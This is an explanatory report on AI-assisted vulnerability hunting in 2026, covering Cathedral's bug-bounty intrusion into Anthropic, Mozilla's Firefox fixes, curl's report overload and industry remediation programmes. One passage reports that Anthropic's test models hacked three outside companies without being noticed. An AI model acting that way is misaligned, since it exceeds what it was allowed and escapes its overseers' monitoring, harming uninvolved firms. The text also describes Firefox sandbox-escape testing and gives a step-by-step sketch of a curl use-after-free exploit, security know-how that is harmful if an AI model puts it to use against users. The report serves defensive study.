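In October, Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency, got into Anthropic's business systems while taking part in the company's bug bounty, which pays outside researchers for reporting flaws. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a draft report by Cathedral, reviewed by The Washington Post, in which the startup's AI agents found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. But Anthropic pointed out that the researchers had first spent several days failing to break into its own software.

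The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages. Some of these messages discussed advanced AI models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report. Anthropic described the access as a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and basic user account records. It said the agents did not reach conversations with Claude, source code or model weights, which would let a thief run the model elsewhere.

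The two companies disagree mainly about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral behaved properly. Cathedral called it a wake-up call for American companies and said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its monitoring caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the same flaws.

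Both have reasons to present the facts in their own favour. Cathedral sells AI security tools to governments and companies, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company who reviewed the report for the Post, gave a more neutral assessment. He thought that Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but that connecting outside software to company systems is a risk everywhere.

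Anthropic's quick response here is better evidence that its monitoring works than the April case, but that monitoring has also missed intrusions by its own models. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company* (2026) reported in July that systems Anthropic was testing had hacked three outside companies earlier in the year without anyone noticing. Other developers have had breaches too. Yildirim notes that outside researchers exposed several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in September.

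Model weights are the most obvious target for a thief, but a concentrated defender also holds records of many unfixed flaws, such as Anthropic's backlog of confirmed findings that it has not yet reported. A thief who got these findings could exploit weaknesses in widely used software without the model. Anthropic did not list the systems holding the findings among those Cathedral reached.

If many organisations searched for flaws themselves, each would hold only a small share of the unfixed findings but would often be less secure than a well-secured central operator. For example, if one operator holds 10,000 unfixed findings and has a 1% chance each year of losing them all, an average of 100 leak per year. If 1,000 organisations instead hold ten each, and each has a 5% chance of losing them, the average rises to 500, but a thief would have to break into all 1,000 to get the full list. Faster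 reporting and repair would reduce the losses under both arrangements, because a stolen finding is much less useful once users have installed the fix.

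## Firefox and curl: the same kind of report received by a vendor and by a small open-source team

How quickly a flaw gets repaired depends a great deal on who receives the report. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude models produced findings for both Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the maintainers of curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities from Mythos Preview in a single release. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (daniel.haxx.se) that the maintainers received 45 reports in one email in November and agreed that five were vulnerabilities. Mozilla called its experience hopeful, while Stenberg wrote that curl's maintainers were close to the limit of what they could manage.

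### How Mozilla found the flaws

Early in the year, Anthropic's researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code on websites. SC Media reports that the model found its first vulnerability within 20 minutes. The researchers checked the flaw and a patch the model had written, then sent both to Mozilla. Mozilla invited them to send further findings "in bulk" without checking them first.

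Anthropic's reports to Mozilla came with small test cases that reproduced each bug. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, its engineers could verify the reports quickly and began adding fixes within hours. Anthropic submitted 112 reports, and Mozilla classed 22 as vulnerabilities, 14 of them high severity. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) describes the other 90 or so as ordinary bugs such as crashes and logic errors.

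Mozilla then built its own system for finding bugs, described in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Mozilla had earlier asked older models, such as GPT-4, to point out flaws in risky code, but they raised too many false alarms. It now gives each agent a source file and a temporary virtual machine, and tells it, more or less, that the file contains a bug it must find and prove. The agent reads the code, guesses at a flaw, and writes and runs a test to trigger it. The system reports a flaw only if a test produces a failure.

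Some of the hardest flaws to find were in Firefox's sandbox. The browser runs each website in a separate process with few privileges, so an attacker who takes over that process usually needs a second flaw to reach the rest of the computer. To look for the second flaw, Mozilla lets the agent rewrite the code inside the sandboxed process, as an attacker who had taken it over could, and then try to get out. Mozilla found that this covered the sandbox boundary much better than fuzzing had. The logs also recorded many attempts to escape by a route that Mozilla had closed earlier by changing the browser's design, which is decent evidence that such hardening works against AI systems too.

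After the search tool found a bug, Mozilla had to check whether it was already known, enter it in a tracker, rate its severity and get a fix into the right release. It built these steps around Firefox's own code and procedures, with constant feedback from the engineers who received the bugs. Mozilla thinks other projects could reuse the search tool but would have to build the rest. Once the whole system worked, replacing Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview was easy.

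Of the 271 flaws, Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw, not that anyone has built a working attack. Mozilla treats certain memory errors as exploitable without trying to exploit them, because its engineers' time is better spent finding and fixing more bugs. This is sensible for a repair effort, but it means Mozilla's count of high-severity flaws can't be compared directly with the count from a project whose maintainers argue over each rating.

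### Who wrote the fixes

Mozilla shipped fixes for 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The total includes the 271 from Mythos Preview, 41 that outsiders reported and 111 that Mozilla found itself. About a third of those 111 also came from Mythos Preview but were fixed in other releases.

Over 100 people contributed code, averaging roughly four fixes each in the month, while others ran the search system, triaged the findings, tested the fixes and managed the releases. That is a heavy but manageable load for people whose employer has told them to put other work aside. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, which announced the 271 fixes, warns other teams that they "may need to reprioritize everything else" to do the same. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said that very large companies were moving thousands of engineers from other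 projects to fix what AI had found. According to index.vn, he also thought that access to the tools might not be enough for smaller projects, because they mainly lack people. Index.vn also reports that Mozilla's work with Anthropic was not formally part of Project Glasswing.

Mozilla also saved some administrative work by grouping 316 internally found bugs in Firefox 150, including the 271, under three CVE identifiers. The release's CVE count therefore greatly understates the number of bugs found.

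### How a fix reaches a Firefox user

*Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, April 2026) agrees that this technology favours defenders, but only if they can patch and get the patches to users quickly. That condition is right, because Firefox's source code is public and attackers can sometimes read a fix before users have it.

Mozilla's *The Firefox release process* describes how fixes reached users under the four-week schedule that Mozilla used until September. A fix first went into the main code and, within about 12 hours, into a test version called Nightly. It moved to the beta version at the next four-weekly merge and reached ordinary users four weeks later, so a fix that wasn't expedited took four to eight weeks. Release managers could move an urgent fix directly into the beta or the current release, which is probably why the Firefox fix in Xiao and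 colleagues' experiment was public for only 18 days before users got it.

In 2026 Mozilla twice shortened the time between finishing a fix and shipping it. Until May it scheduled one small update, known as a dot release, in the middle of each four-week cycle. Finished fixes sometimes waited weeks to ship, so Meehan (2026), in *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*, announced a dot release in each of the three weeks between major versions. If a fix can go into any scheduled release, the change cuts its average wait from 7 days to 3.5. Firefox has about 200 million monthly users (Mozilla, 2026), so the change reduces exposure by up to 700 million machine-days for each flaw that attackers can exploit as soon as the fix becomes public. The real reduction is smaller, because Mozilla was already shipping extra updates when it had to.

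Then, on 1 September, Mozilla began releasing a new major version every two weeks. Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026) explains that some versions had needed several dot releases, including six for Firefox 152, and that there will now be fewer. Urgent fixes may arrive no faster than under the weekly plan, but fixes that don't qualify for a dot release no longer wait for a four-week cycle to end. Mozilla acknowledged that the faster schedule could burn out the volunteers who answer many support questions, because questions rise by about 30% in the first ten days after each release.

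Most users don't have to do anything to get the new version. On Windows and macOS the browser updates itself, and on Ubuntu the update comes through the system's usual software channels, as OMG! Ubuntu (2026) explains. But Mozilla first offers an update to only 25% of the browsers that check for one. hearsum.ca's *Streamlining throttled rollout of Firefox releases*, an older description by someone who worked on the system, says that Mozilla paused the rollout after about 24 hours. This limits the damage from a faulty update, but most users have to wait more than a day for an ordinary security fix.

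Mozilla can move faster in an emergency. Researchers demonstrated two attacks on Firefox at the hacking contest Pwn2Own in 2025, and Mozilla released fixed versions on the same day as the second demonstration, according to its *Firefox Security Response to pwn2own 2025* (2025).

These times measure when an update becomes available, but some users install it much later. Partly to protect those users, Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) gives the rule as waiting until most users have the update. The 27-day half-life that Lbath and colleagues cite for silent updates is a rough guide to how quickly users update. Firefox may well do better, since daily users give it frequent chances to update.

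### Long-support versions and derived browsers

The system is weaker for people who use an older version or a browser that others have built from Firefox's code. Many companies choose the Extended Support Release (ESR), which gets new features only once a year. Mozilla describes its smaller updates as covering critical stability or security bugs, and acknowledges that some organisations' systems prevent automatic updates. Judging by that description, some fixes for less serious flaws may not reach ESR users until the next yearly version, and Mozilla rated 91 of the 271 flaws moderate or low. OMG! Ubuntu's conclusion that ESR involves no trade-off between stability and safety therefore seems too optimistic.

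Old versions also need their own fixes. In August, Mozilla (2026) published a separate advisory for ESR 115.39, from a branch that began in 2023, while also supporting the newer ESR 140. A central vendor can do this work for its users, but each extra branch takes time that its engineers could spend on the current browser.

Developers of browsers based on Firefox have to repeat some of the work. Tor Browser, which hides its users' identity and location, is built on Firefox ESR. When Firefox 148 came out in February with fixes for the flaws in Anthropic's first reports, Tor's developers had to copy over its security fixes as well as move to the latest ESR, according to the change list in Tor Project's *New Release* for version 15.0.7. The same month, ma1 (2026), in *New Release*, warned people on Windows 7 or 8 and some older versions of macOS that the Tor Project did not guarantee them any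 further updates. Some of them may never receive a fix even if Mozilla ships it on time.

### curl and its bug bounty

Almost every curl user depends on someone else to deliver a fix. The project's library, libcurl, handles downloads and uploads inside phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. Stenberg's estimates range from 20 to 30 billion installations, at least 100 for each Firefox user. The maintainers publish source code, and each Linux distributor or device maker decides when to ship the new version.

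In the autumn and winter of 2025–26, curl's security team was dealing with many incorrect reports written with AI. At the end of January 2026 it stopped paying for vulnerability reports and moved reporting to GitHub. But GitHub emailed the full text of secret reports, and the team could not publish the ones it rejected, so on 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, its previous reporting site, without the payments. Stenberg describes this in the posts collected with daniel.haxx.se's *Scrutinize our assessments*. The number of reports had fallen sharply since the bounty ended, though he wasn't sure how much of that was due to the change of site.

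The relief was short, and by June Stenberg was describing about four months of huge pressure. So payments can't have been the main reason people sent reports, at least once good tools made bugs easy to find. Mozilla instead kept its bounty and made the rules stricter. It now pays only for reports with a simple test case that reproduces the bug, and it reserves a seven-day period for its own automated tools, after outside researchers had sometimes found bugs before those tools did.

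### The Mythos scan in May

Stenberg accepted the Linux Foundation's offer to arrange access to Mythos Preview, as it was doing for open-source projects. The access never arrived, so someone who had it scanned curl's code for him and sent a report on 6 May. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated its severity low. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation explained, and the last was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, with hardly any false alarms among them.

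Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing. Over the previous eight to ten months, tools from other companies, including OpenAI's Codex Security, had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl and perhaps a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. But he also pointed out that those tools had easier bugs to find. So the difference between one confirmed flaw in curl and 271 in Firefox doesn't show that the model was worse at reading curl. Curl has 176,000 lines of code, far fewer than a browser, and people had already searched it unusually thoroughly.

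### The July pause

Throughout July, curl accepted no vulnerability reports. Stenberg called this a "summer of bliss". The team delayed its next release by two weeks, to 2 September, to leave time for whatever had piled up. Customers with paid support contracts still got their normal service.

Stenberg later judged the pause one of the project's best decisions in a long while. Maintainers reviewed features that had been waiting, improved the documentation and took time off. They ignored one report that someone emailed anyway, and no emergency came up. Several other projects took a break too. Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had gained anything, though he thought it unlikely. The pause delayed reports without reducing the number of flaws in curl, and he expected more duplicates when the reports arrived.

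The pause was also a small test of whether companies would pay for faster attention. Anyone worried about July could have bought a support contract, but nobody did, so the pause brought the project no new money. Stenberg took this to mean that commercial users weren't worried. Another explanation is free-riding, which Hirshleifer's theory predicts for best-shot tasks such as repairing a shared library. A single month with little notice isn't enough evidence to decide between the two.

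### CVE-2026-92392

On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw in curl after finding it with the OSS Scanner. Curl's team confirmed it within hours. It was only the third flaw since 2021 that the team had rated high severity.

The flaw was in uploads over HTTP/2, a protocol that lets several transfers share a connection. An attack would work roughly as follows. A malicious server pauses an upload, sends part of a reply and then cancels the transfer. Curl shuts the transfer down but keeps a pointer to the memory that described it, which the application then frees. When libcurl later cleans up, it puts new data from the server in the same place, follows the old pointer and treats that data as part of its own records. Those records include the address of a function to run, so the server can choose what runs next. Along the way, curl sends the server information about its memory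 layout, which the attacker needs to pick a useful address.

The curl project rated the flaw high instead of critical because a real attack would be difficult. The upload has to be about 135 kilobytes, the attacker must know exactly how the victim's system arranges memory, and there is room for only about 23 bytes of the attacker's data. Stenberg expected most attempts just to crash the program.

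Curl normally releases a new version every eight weeks. The team shortened this cycle to six and shipped the fix on 14 October, 29 days after the report, along with fixes for 21 less serious vulnerabilities. It warned Linux distributors and paying customers beforehand. The team could have released the fix sooner, but Stenberg did not want to introduce new problems by rushing. Under Anthropic's upcoming 30-day limit for serious flaws, curl would have had one day to spare, even with the earlier release date.

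The flaw also casts some doubt on the May scan, which found no memory-safety flaws and listed HTTP/2 among the areas it covered. Finding nothing in one scan is poor evidence that a program is safe, and if the mistake was already in the code in May, this scan missed the most important flaw reported to curl this year.

### The 45 reports of 5 November

Curl joined the OSS Scanner at the end of October and received its first batch of reports by email on 5 November. The batch contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated medium and the rest low, and 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg entered the 45 in curl's public tracker over several days, partly by script, so the team would not receive them all at once.

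The maintainers confirmed five of the reports as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The last report was completely wrong. It had the correct behaviour backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. This tally covers the whole batch and replaces VulnCheck's earlier count of 34.

| Batch | Claude system | Reports | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Not bugs, or wrong |
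|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, early 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 112 | 22 | about 90 | none |
| curl, May 2026 | Mythos Preview | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| curl, November 2026 | OSS Scanner | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

In both the Firefox batch and curl's November batch, about 80% of the reports were ordinary bugs. The batches differed in other ways. Anthropic had labelled all 45 of curl's reports as vulnerabilities, and curl had recently raised its standard for the lowest rating. Even so, report quality doesn't seem to explain why Mozilla found its reports so much easier to deal with than curl did.

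Stenberg thought the November reports were of high quality but much too long, and that they labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. About 43% of other reports to curl earlier in the year had turned out to be ordinary bugs. Some of the November reports came with a patch that was almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the report and write the fix. Most described problems that no user had ever run into. When Stenberg wrote about the batch, the team had not yet dealt with 11 of the 41 real problems, and he was considering leaving the service if the findings stayed this trivial.

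### Why accurate reports are more work

Reports of invented flaws have almost disappeared from curl since the spring, probably mainly because newer AI systems can run the program. A model that only reads code can write a convincing description of a flaw that doesn't exist, but it can't write a test that triggers it. Mozilla saw the same change in its own system for finding flaws. Reporters benefit too, because a model can now write a test that triggers a real flaw after a prompt or two, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a report.

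Real reports take much longer to handle than false ones. Suppose that rejecting an invented report takes an hour, and that confirming, fixing, testing and documenting a real bug takes eight. Handling 100 reports then takes 135 hours if 5% are real, and 737 hours if 91% are real, as in the November batch. For curl's maintainers, the number of reports has risen along with the share that are real. Stenberg counted hundreds within a few months, all written with some help from AI.

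Each confirmed vulnerability in curl also gets its own CVE and an advisory explaining how the flaw works, which versions have it and when it entered the code. Mozilla could put 154 internal bugs under one identifier and deliver all the fixes through its updater. Curl's users find out about a flaw mainly through the CVE and then have to act. With billions of installations, every new CVE makes work for security teams around the world, so Stenberg thinks it is irresponsible to issue one for a flaw that could hardly ever cause harm. The maintainers therefore spend time deciding whether a bug is serious enough to call a vulnerability, a step Mozilla can largely skip.

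Curl can't ignore the small ones either, because a reporter can appeal to MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE system. One reporter did so in February over a bug that curl had already fixed, involving web addresses that begin with a dot. MITRE asked the team to explain its decision, then asked again in May and June. On 24 June it agreed with curl that the bug did not need a CVE.

### Handling reports in public

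Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities as ordinary public issues on GitHub. Only high and critical ones stay private on HackerOne. A maintainer labels each new issue for assessment, anyone can comment, and the team settles on a severity or decides it is just a bug. The team adds the fix to the code as soon as it works. The CVE and the advisory come out with the next release.

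Stenberg called the change a survival strategy. He didn't expect it to reduce the work per report, but he hoped more people would share that work. Whenever curl published a set of fixes, researchers had been using AI to look for similar mistakes nearby or for gaps in the fixes. If they can see a fix while the team is still working on it, they can point out these problems before the release. Distributors can also follow the fixes earlier.

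Attackers can read the reports too, and Stenberg accepted that this gives them slightly more time to use a flaw. Curl was already adding minor fixes to its public code as soon as they were ready, so an attacker who studied the changes could see them up to eight weeks before a release. Now the attacker also gets an explanation, often with a working test, before any fix exists. The 11 unresolved problems from November were public in this way. None was serious, but attackers often combine several bugs, as Firefox's experience shows, so low ratings do not fully guarantee safety.

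A researcher might also publish a serious flaw by mistake, thinking it was minor. Stenberg considered this unlikely because researchers almost never understate what they have found. Anthropic's results support him, since Claude rated far more of its findings as serious than maintainers did. On balance the policy looks reasonable for a team this short of time, because private reports are of little use to users if nobody has time to read them.

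### Staff, pay and control over updates

Mozilla could assign more than 100 people to the problem because it employs engineers and can change their priorities. Curl's security team is small, and its members' income from curl comes mainly from support contracts that a few of them sell. Those contracts require them to provide secure releases but don't pay for handling a surge of reports from people who aren't customers.

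Mozilla also had more control over when the work arrived. Most of its 271 findings came from its own system, which it could slow down or point at another part of the browser. Curl's reports come from strangers, and its team could slow them only by pausing reporting or changing the rules. Even the OSS Scanner, which the team had chosen to join, sent 45 reports on its first day.

How much a fix helps users depends partly on who controls updates. Mozilla can give most of its users a new version within days of finishing it. After curl's release on 14 October, each distributor and device maker still had to add it to its own products, and some devices will never get it. A faster curl team would shorten only the time before the release. Giving curl Mozilla's staff would therefore help the maintainers a great deal, but it would not protect curl's users as well as Firefox's users are protected.

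The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and Android phones, helps separate these explanations. It has far more paid staff than curl, because companies such as Red Hat, Google and Intel employ many of its developers. Like curl, though, it publishes source code that distributors and device makers turn into updates. Its maintainers have gone further than curl in giving up secrecy, with a rule that bugs found with a language model count as already public. This suggests that a shortage of staff is not the only reason to do so. The risk that someone else will find the same bug is just as high for a well-staffed project.

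OpenSSL is a closer match to curl in how its fixes reach users, but it has a company behind it. Anton Arapov of that company welcomed even Anthropic's unedited model output, much as Mozilla had. So paid staff seem to matter most to whether a project can cope with the reports, while control over updates determines how long its users stay exposed afterwards. Four projects are too few to be confident of this, and curl's maintainers may also be stricter about what they accept as a vulnerability.

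## Codename MDASH and Red Hat Lightwell: checking and fixing done on behalf of open-source projects

Mozilla coped with its surge of reports because it could assign paid engineers to the work. A project like curl could get similar help if another organisation's engineers checked the findings and prepared the fixes, leaving the maintainers to decide only what went into the code. Results from two such arrangements came out in autumn 2026. GitHub and its owner Microsoft checked the findings for six projects in a pilot called Codename MDASH. Red Hat and its parent company IBM repair open-source libraries for paying customers through a business called Lightwell.

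### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

MDASH is a Microsoft system in which teams of AI agents look for flaws and test whether attackers could exploit them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud*). In the pilot, it produced thousands of raw findings, which GitHub and Microsoft reduced to 99 private reports (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, fewer than 5% of the findings became reports.

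Developers use two of the six projects, AutoGPT and FastMCP, to build AI agents and connect them to tools. The other four are the web server Caddy, the web framework Express, the image-processing program ImageMagick and the Java networking library Netty. People and automated systems download software related to the six projects more than 20 billion times a month.

The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) describes how the findings were filtered. Microsoft's security model, MAI Cyber, scanned each project's code. GitHub Security Lab, which researches vulnerabilities in open-source software, then removed duplicates. In the picture decoder from the earlier example, an agent might report the unchecked width once in the copying routine and again in every function that calls it, although one fix would resolve all the reports. Seven researchers from Microsoft's FORGE Lab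 then checked by hand that each remaining flaw was real and worked out a specific fix. The maintainers received a private report only after these steps.

### What the checking cost

The manual checking took about two days per project. If one person did it, the whole pilot took 12 working days, or about an hour for each report sent. If all seven researchers worked on both days, it took 84 working days, or nearly seven hours per report. Neither figure includes the Security Lab's work on duplicates or the work of building and running MDASH. Checking 2,000 findings in 12 days would have left less than three minutes for each, so the earlier steps probably removed most of them.

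An ImageMagick maintainer told the organisers that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, before any work on a fix, and that the checked reports made this much faster. At half an hour each, reading 2,000 unfiltered findings would have taken about 1,000 hours, or four weeks of full-time work per project. So an hour of a researcher's time probably saved maintainers several hours, mostly because they never had to read the findings that were filtered out.

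The reports that got through still made a lot of work for maintainers. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week. The pilot sent each project an average of 16 or 17, which is five to eight weeks' worth at that rate. A Netty maintainer said that fixing flaws depended entirely on maintainers' limited time, and that finding them was no longer the bottleneck.

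Express shows how limited maintainers' time is. Gascón's *Newsletter #017* (2026) reports that unpaid volunteers do most of the security triage and patching in the JavaScript ecosystem. The OpenJS Foundation, which issues CVEs for Express and many other JavaScript projects, published 146 by late October, compared with three in all of 2025. Its CVE team followed curl's example and stopped all security work for almost three weeks from 17 September. Express joined the break, and as with curl, no emergency came up.

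### How many reports led to fixes

By 15 November maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of those fixes had reached a release. Maintainers had therefore accepted at least 55 reports. 商傳媒 does not report how many of the other 44 they rejected and how many were still waiting.

The share fixed is high compared with most of the programmes described earlier.

| Programme | Checking before the report | Reports | Fixed | Share |
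|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source scans | Outside firms checked about a third | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| OpenAI's Patch the Planet | An engineer worked with each project for a week | 2,055 | 472 | 23% |
| MDASH pilot | Researchers checked every report | 99 | 55 | 56% |
| MDASH on the Linux kernel | FORGE Lab investigated the findings | 59 | 38 | 64% |
| Cornelißen's German project | A reproducible proof with every report | 120 | about 96 | 80% |

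The Linux figures come from *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026). Of the 59 reports, 33 received CVEs, and FORGE Lab researchers built eight exploits that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine.

More checking seems to go with more fixes, but the table doesn't show that it causes them, because the reports differ in age and severity. The six pilot projects had also all received support, including security training, from the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund, so they were probably better prepared than most. The pilot's share should rise as maintainers get to the remaining reports.

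GitHub Security Lab reports a fix rate of 95% for its own audits, which are separate from the pilot. Peter Stöckli, a researcher there, attributes this partly to the lab's follow-up after it reports a flaw. In Zorz's (2026) interview, *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, he explains that a person validates every finding and includes a proof of concept, which demonstrates that the flaw is real. Researchers usually send reports from their own accounts, so maintainers know whom to ask, and then help write and test the fix.

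The lab's AI agents also write a threat model before they look for flaws, as Apache's project committees did. A library's whole purpose may be to run commands, and a function that does so is an exploitable flaw only if untrusted data can reach it unintentionally.

The pilot's careful checking led to 55 fixes, compared with 629 from Anthropic's much larger effort, but it could be scaled up. At one to seven hours per report, giving all 5,087 of Anthropic's reports the same treatment would take about 2.5 to 17 person-years, which a large AI company could afford. Finding enough maintainers to review and release the fixes would be harder. By mid-November, 41 of the pilot's fixes had not yet reached a release. Attackers could study any of these that were already in public code before they were released, as they could with Firefox's fixes.

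A central team can also remove only the duplicate reports it knows about. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws. MDASH's filter can't stop an outsider from sending Netty a bug that Microsoft has already reported.

### Lightwell's repairs for paying customers

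Lightwell does more of the work centrally, because Red Hat also builds the repaired software. Poireault (2026), in *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, reports that Lightwell repaired over 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries between June and early October. IBM and Red Hat say they are investing $5 billion and dedicating 20,000 engineers. That would be about one repair for every 50 engineers over four months, so the 20,000 probably include many who spend little time on these repairs. The early customers are mostly banks and payment companies, including JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs and Visa.

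Lightwell sells two services. Lightwell Network continuously supplies digitally signed builds, along with source code and a list of each build's components. Clearinghouse Premier is for selected companies that keep running an old version of a library because upgrading might break their systems. These companies can report a vulnerability in the exact version they run. Red Hat then triages the flaw, adapts a fix to that version (called backporting), builds the package on its own machines and signs it, so the customer only has to install it.

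Paying customers seem to get the fixes first. Before Red Hat builds a customer's package, it does "upstream coordination", which means checking with the original project that a fix is technically acceptable. But Poireault gives no deadline for merging a fix into the original project, and no count of how many of the 400 have been merged. Many open-source licences also let a company sell a modified version without returning its changes. Customers can rely on getting the repaired build, while everyone else depends on whether and when the maintainers merge and release the fix.

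For backports this is mostly harmless. Volunteers rarely have time to support a ten-year-old version, so without Lightwell there might be no fix. Users of the current version lose nothing if they already have a fix.

New flaws are a harder case, because attackers can learn of a flaw from the repaired build while other users still have it. Suppose a million machines run a library, 50,000 of them belong to customers, and the public release comes 30 days after the customers' build. If attackers already know of the flaw, early delivery prevents up to 1.5 million machine-days of exposure. If they learn of it only by comparing the customers' build with the old one, early delivery adds up to 28.5 million machine-days, because the other 950,000 machines are exposed for up to 30 days. On these invented numbers, early delivery reduces total exposure only if attackers are more than 19 times as likely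 to know already as to learn from the build. Releasing the public fix on the same day would avoid the problem.

The best argument for Lightwell is that it gets somebody to pay for repairs that most users would leave others to fund. Large companies have a reason to pay because they get faster and more convenient repairs, and the original projects benefit if Red Hat contributes the fixes. Banks also seem to need the service. Quincy Castro, head of security at the software company Chainguard, told the magazine Infosecurity that banks had used frontier models to find flaws they were "not equipped to fix".

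### Coalitions and funds

Lightwell was one of at least five industry efforts announced in about two months. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) lists the others as Chainguard's Athena, the Linux Foundation's Akrites, a financial-sector group called the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance, and Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance. In July the US government added Gold Eagle, a programme to collect vulnerability reports and speed up fixes for open-source software and critical infrastructure. Akrites was not due to start work until September, so it is too early to judge its results.

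These groups respond to an increase in work. OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. But six new organisations could make the problem of duplicate reports worse if each scans the same popular libraries with similar models. They would help maintainers most by agreeing on a single place to compare findings before reporting them. Gold Eagle is meant to be that place, though maintainers and companies outside the United States may hesitate to report unfixed flaws to the US government, which also has intelligence agencies.

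Funding for open-source projects is very uneven. In 2024, the Linux Foundation took in $292 million and the Apache Software Foundation $2.4 million, according to *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026). IBM and Red Hat plan to spend about 2,100 times Apache's 2024 income on Lightwell. Six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, cite Apache as an example of projects that depend on volunteers and sponsors.

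GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund pays projects directly. It started in November 2024 in response to failures such as the 2021 flaw in Log4j, a small Java library used in a vast number of business systems. GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* (2025) covers the first 71 projects and reports that the average cloud workload depends on more than 500 components, many maintained by unpaid volunteers. According to GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*, each project in the fund's fourth round was to receive $10,000, three weeks of security training and $100,000 in credits for Microsoft's cloud.

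The cash would pay an engineer earning $200,000 a year for about two and a half weeks. The credits are worth ten times as much, but like Anthropic's $35 million in credits, they buy computing rather than a maintainer's time. The fund's training may matter more than the cash or the credits, because it teaches skills that projects keep. It also gave GitHub and Microsoft a group of prepared projects for the MDASH pilot.

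### Whether AI can write the fixes

If AI could write reliable patches, maintainers would need much less outside help, but the evidence so far is mixed. The FLAWED study, by researchers at the password-manager company 1Password, found that about half of AI-written patches did not work. FLAWED stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects", or patches that look right but aren't. Bressers (2026) interviewed one of the researchers about the study's design in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*.

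They began on 20 May and chose six vulnerabilities with an average severity above 9 out of 10, the sort that a company would want to fix at once and might hand to a language model. All were less than two months old. Many earlier tests used flaws that were six to 18 months old, so the models might have seen the real fixes in training and could repeat them. Using more recent flaws makes FLAWED a better test of how a model would handle a new one.

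Six flaws is a small sample, however, even if the researchers generated many patches for each, because patches for the same flaw tend to succeed or fail for the same reasons. If a model had fixed three of six independent flaws, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%. The flaws were also unusually severe, so the result may not apply to the minor bugs that make up most of curl's reports.

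Other results are similar or considerably better. In DARPA's contest, 99 of the 202 submitted patches were correct, although the winning system got about five out of six right. In the OSS-CRS team's review, 60 to 80% of the patches that had passed every automated check were correct. In Patch the Planet, maintainers had merged 70% of the patches, but paid engineers had worked on them. So the success rate seems to be about half for raw AI patches and perhaps 70% after good automated checks.

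Some of CodeMender's 72 accepted fixes went into projects with up to 4.5 million lines of code, Zorz reports, so AI patches can work in very large programs. The 72 fixes don't give a success rate, because the figure leaves out patches that failed Google's checks or that maintainers rejected.

AI patches can be useful even if half of them are wrong, as long as they are quick to review. Suppose writing a fix takes w hours, reviewing an AI patch takes r hours, and a share p of the patches are right. If the reviewer always spots a bad patch and then writes a new one, the expected time is r + (1 − p)w, which is less than w only when r is less than p × w. If half the patches are right, reviewing has to take less than half as long as writing. For a fix that takes four hours to write, a one-hour review brings the average down to three hours if half the patches are right, and to 2.2 hours if 70% are.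 If the review takes three hours and half the patches are right, the average rises to five hours.

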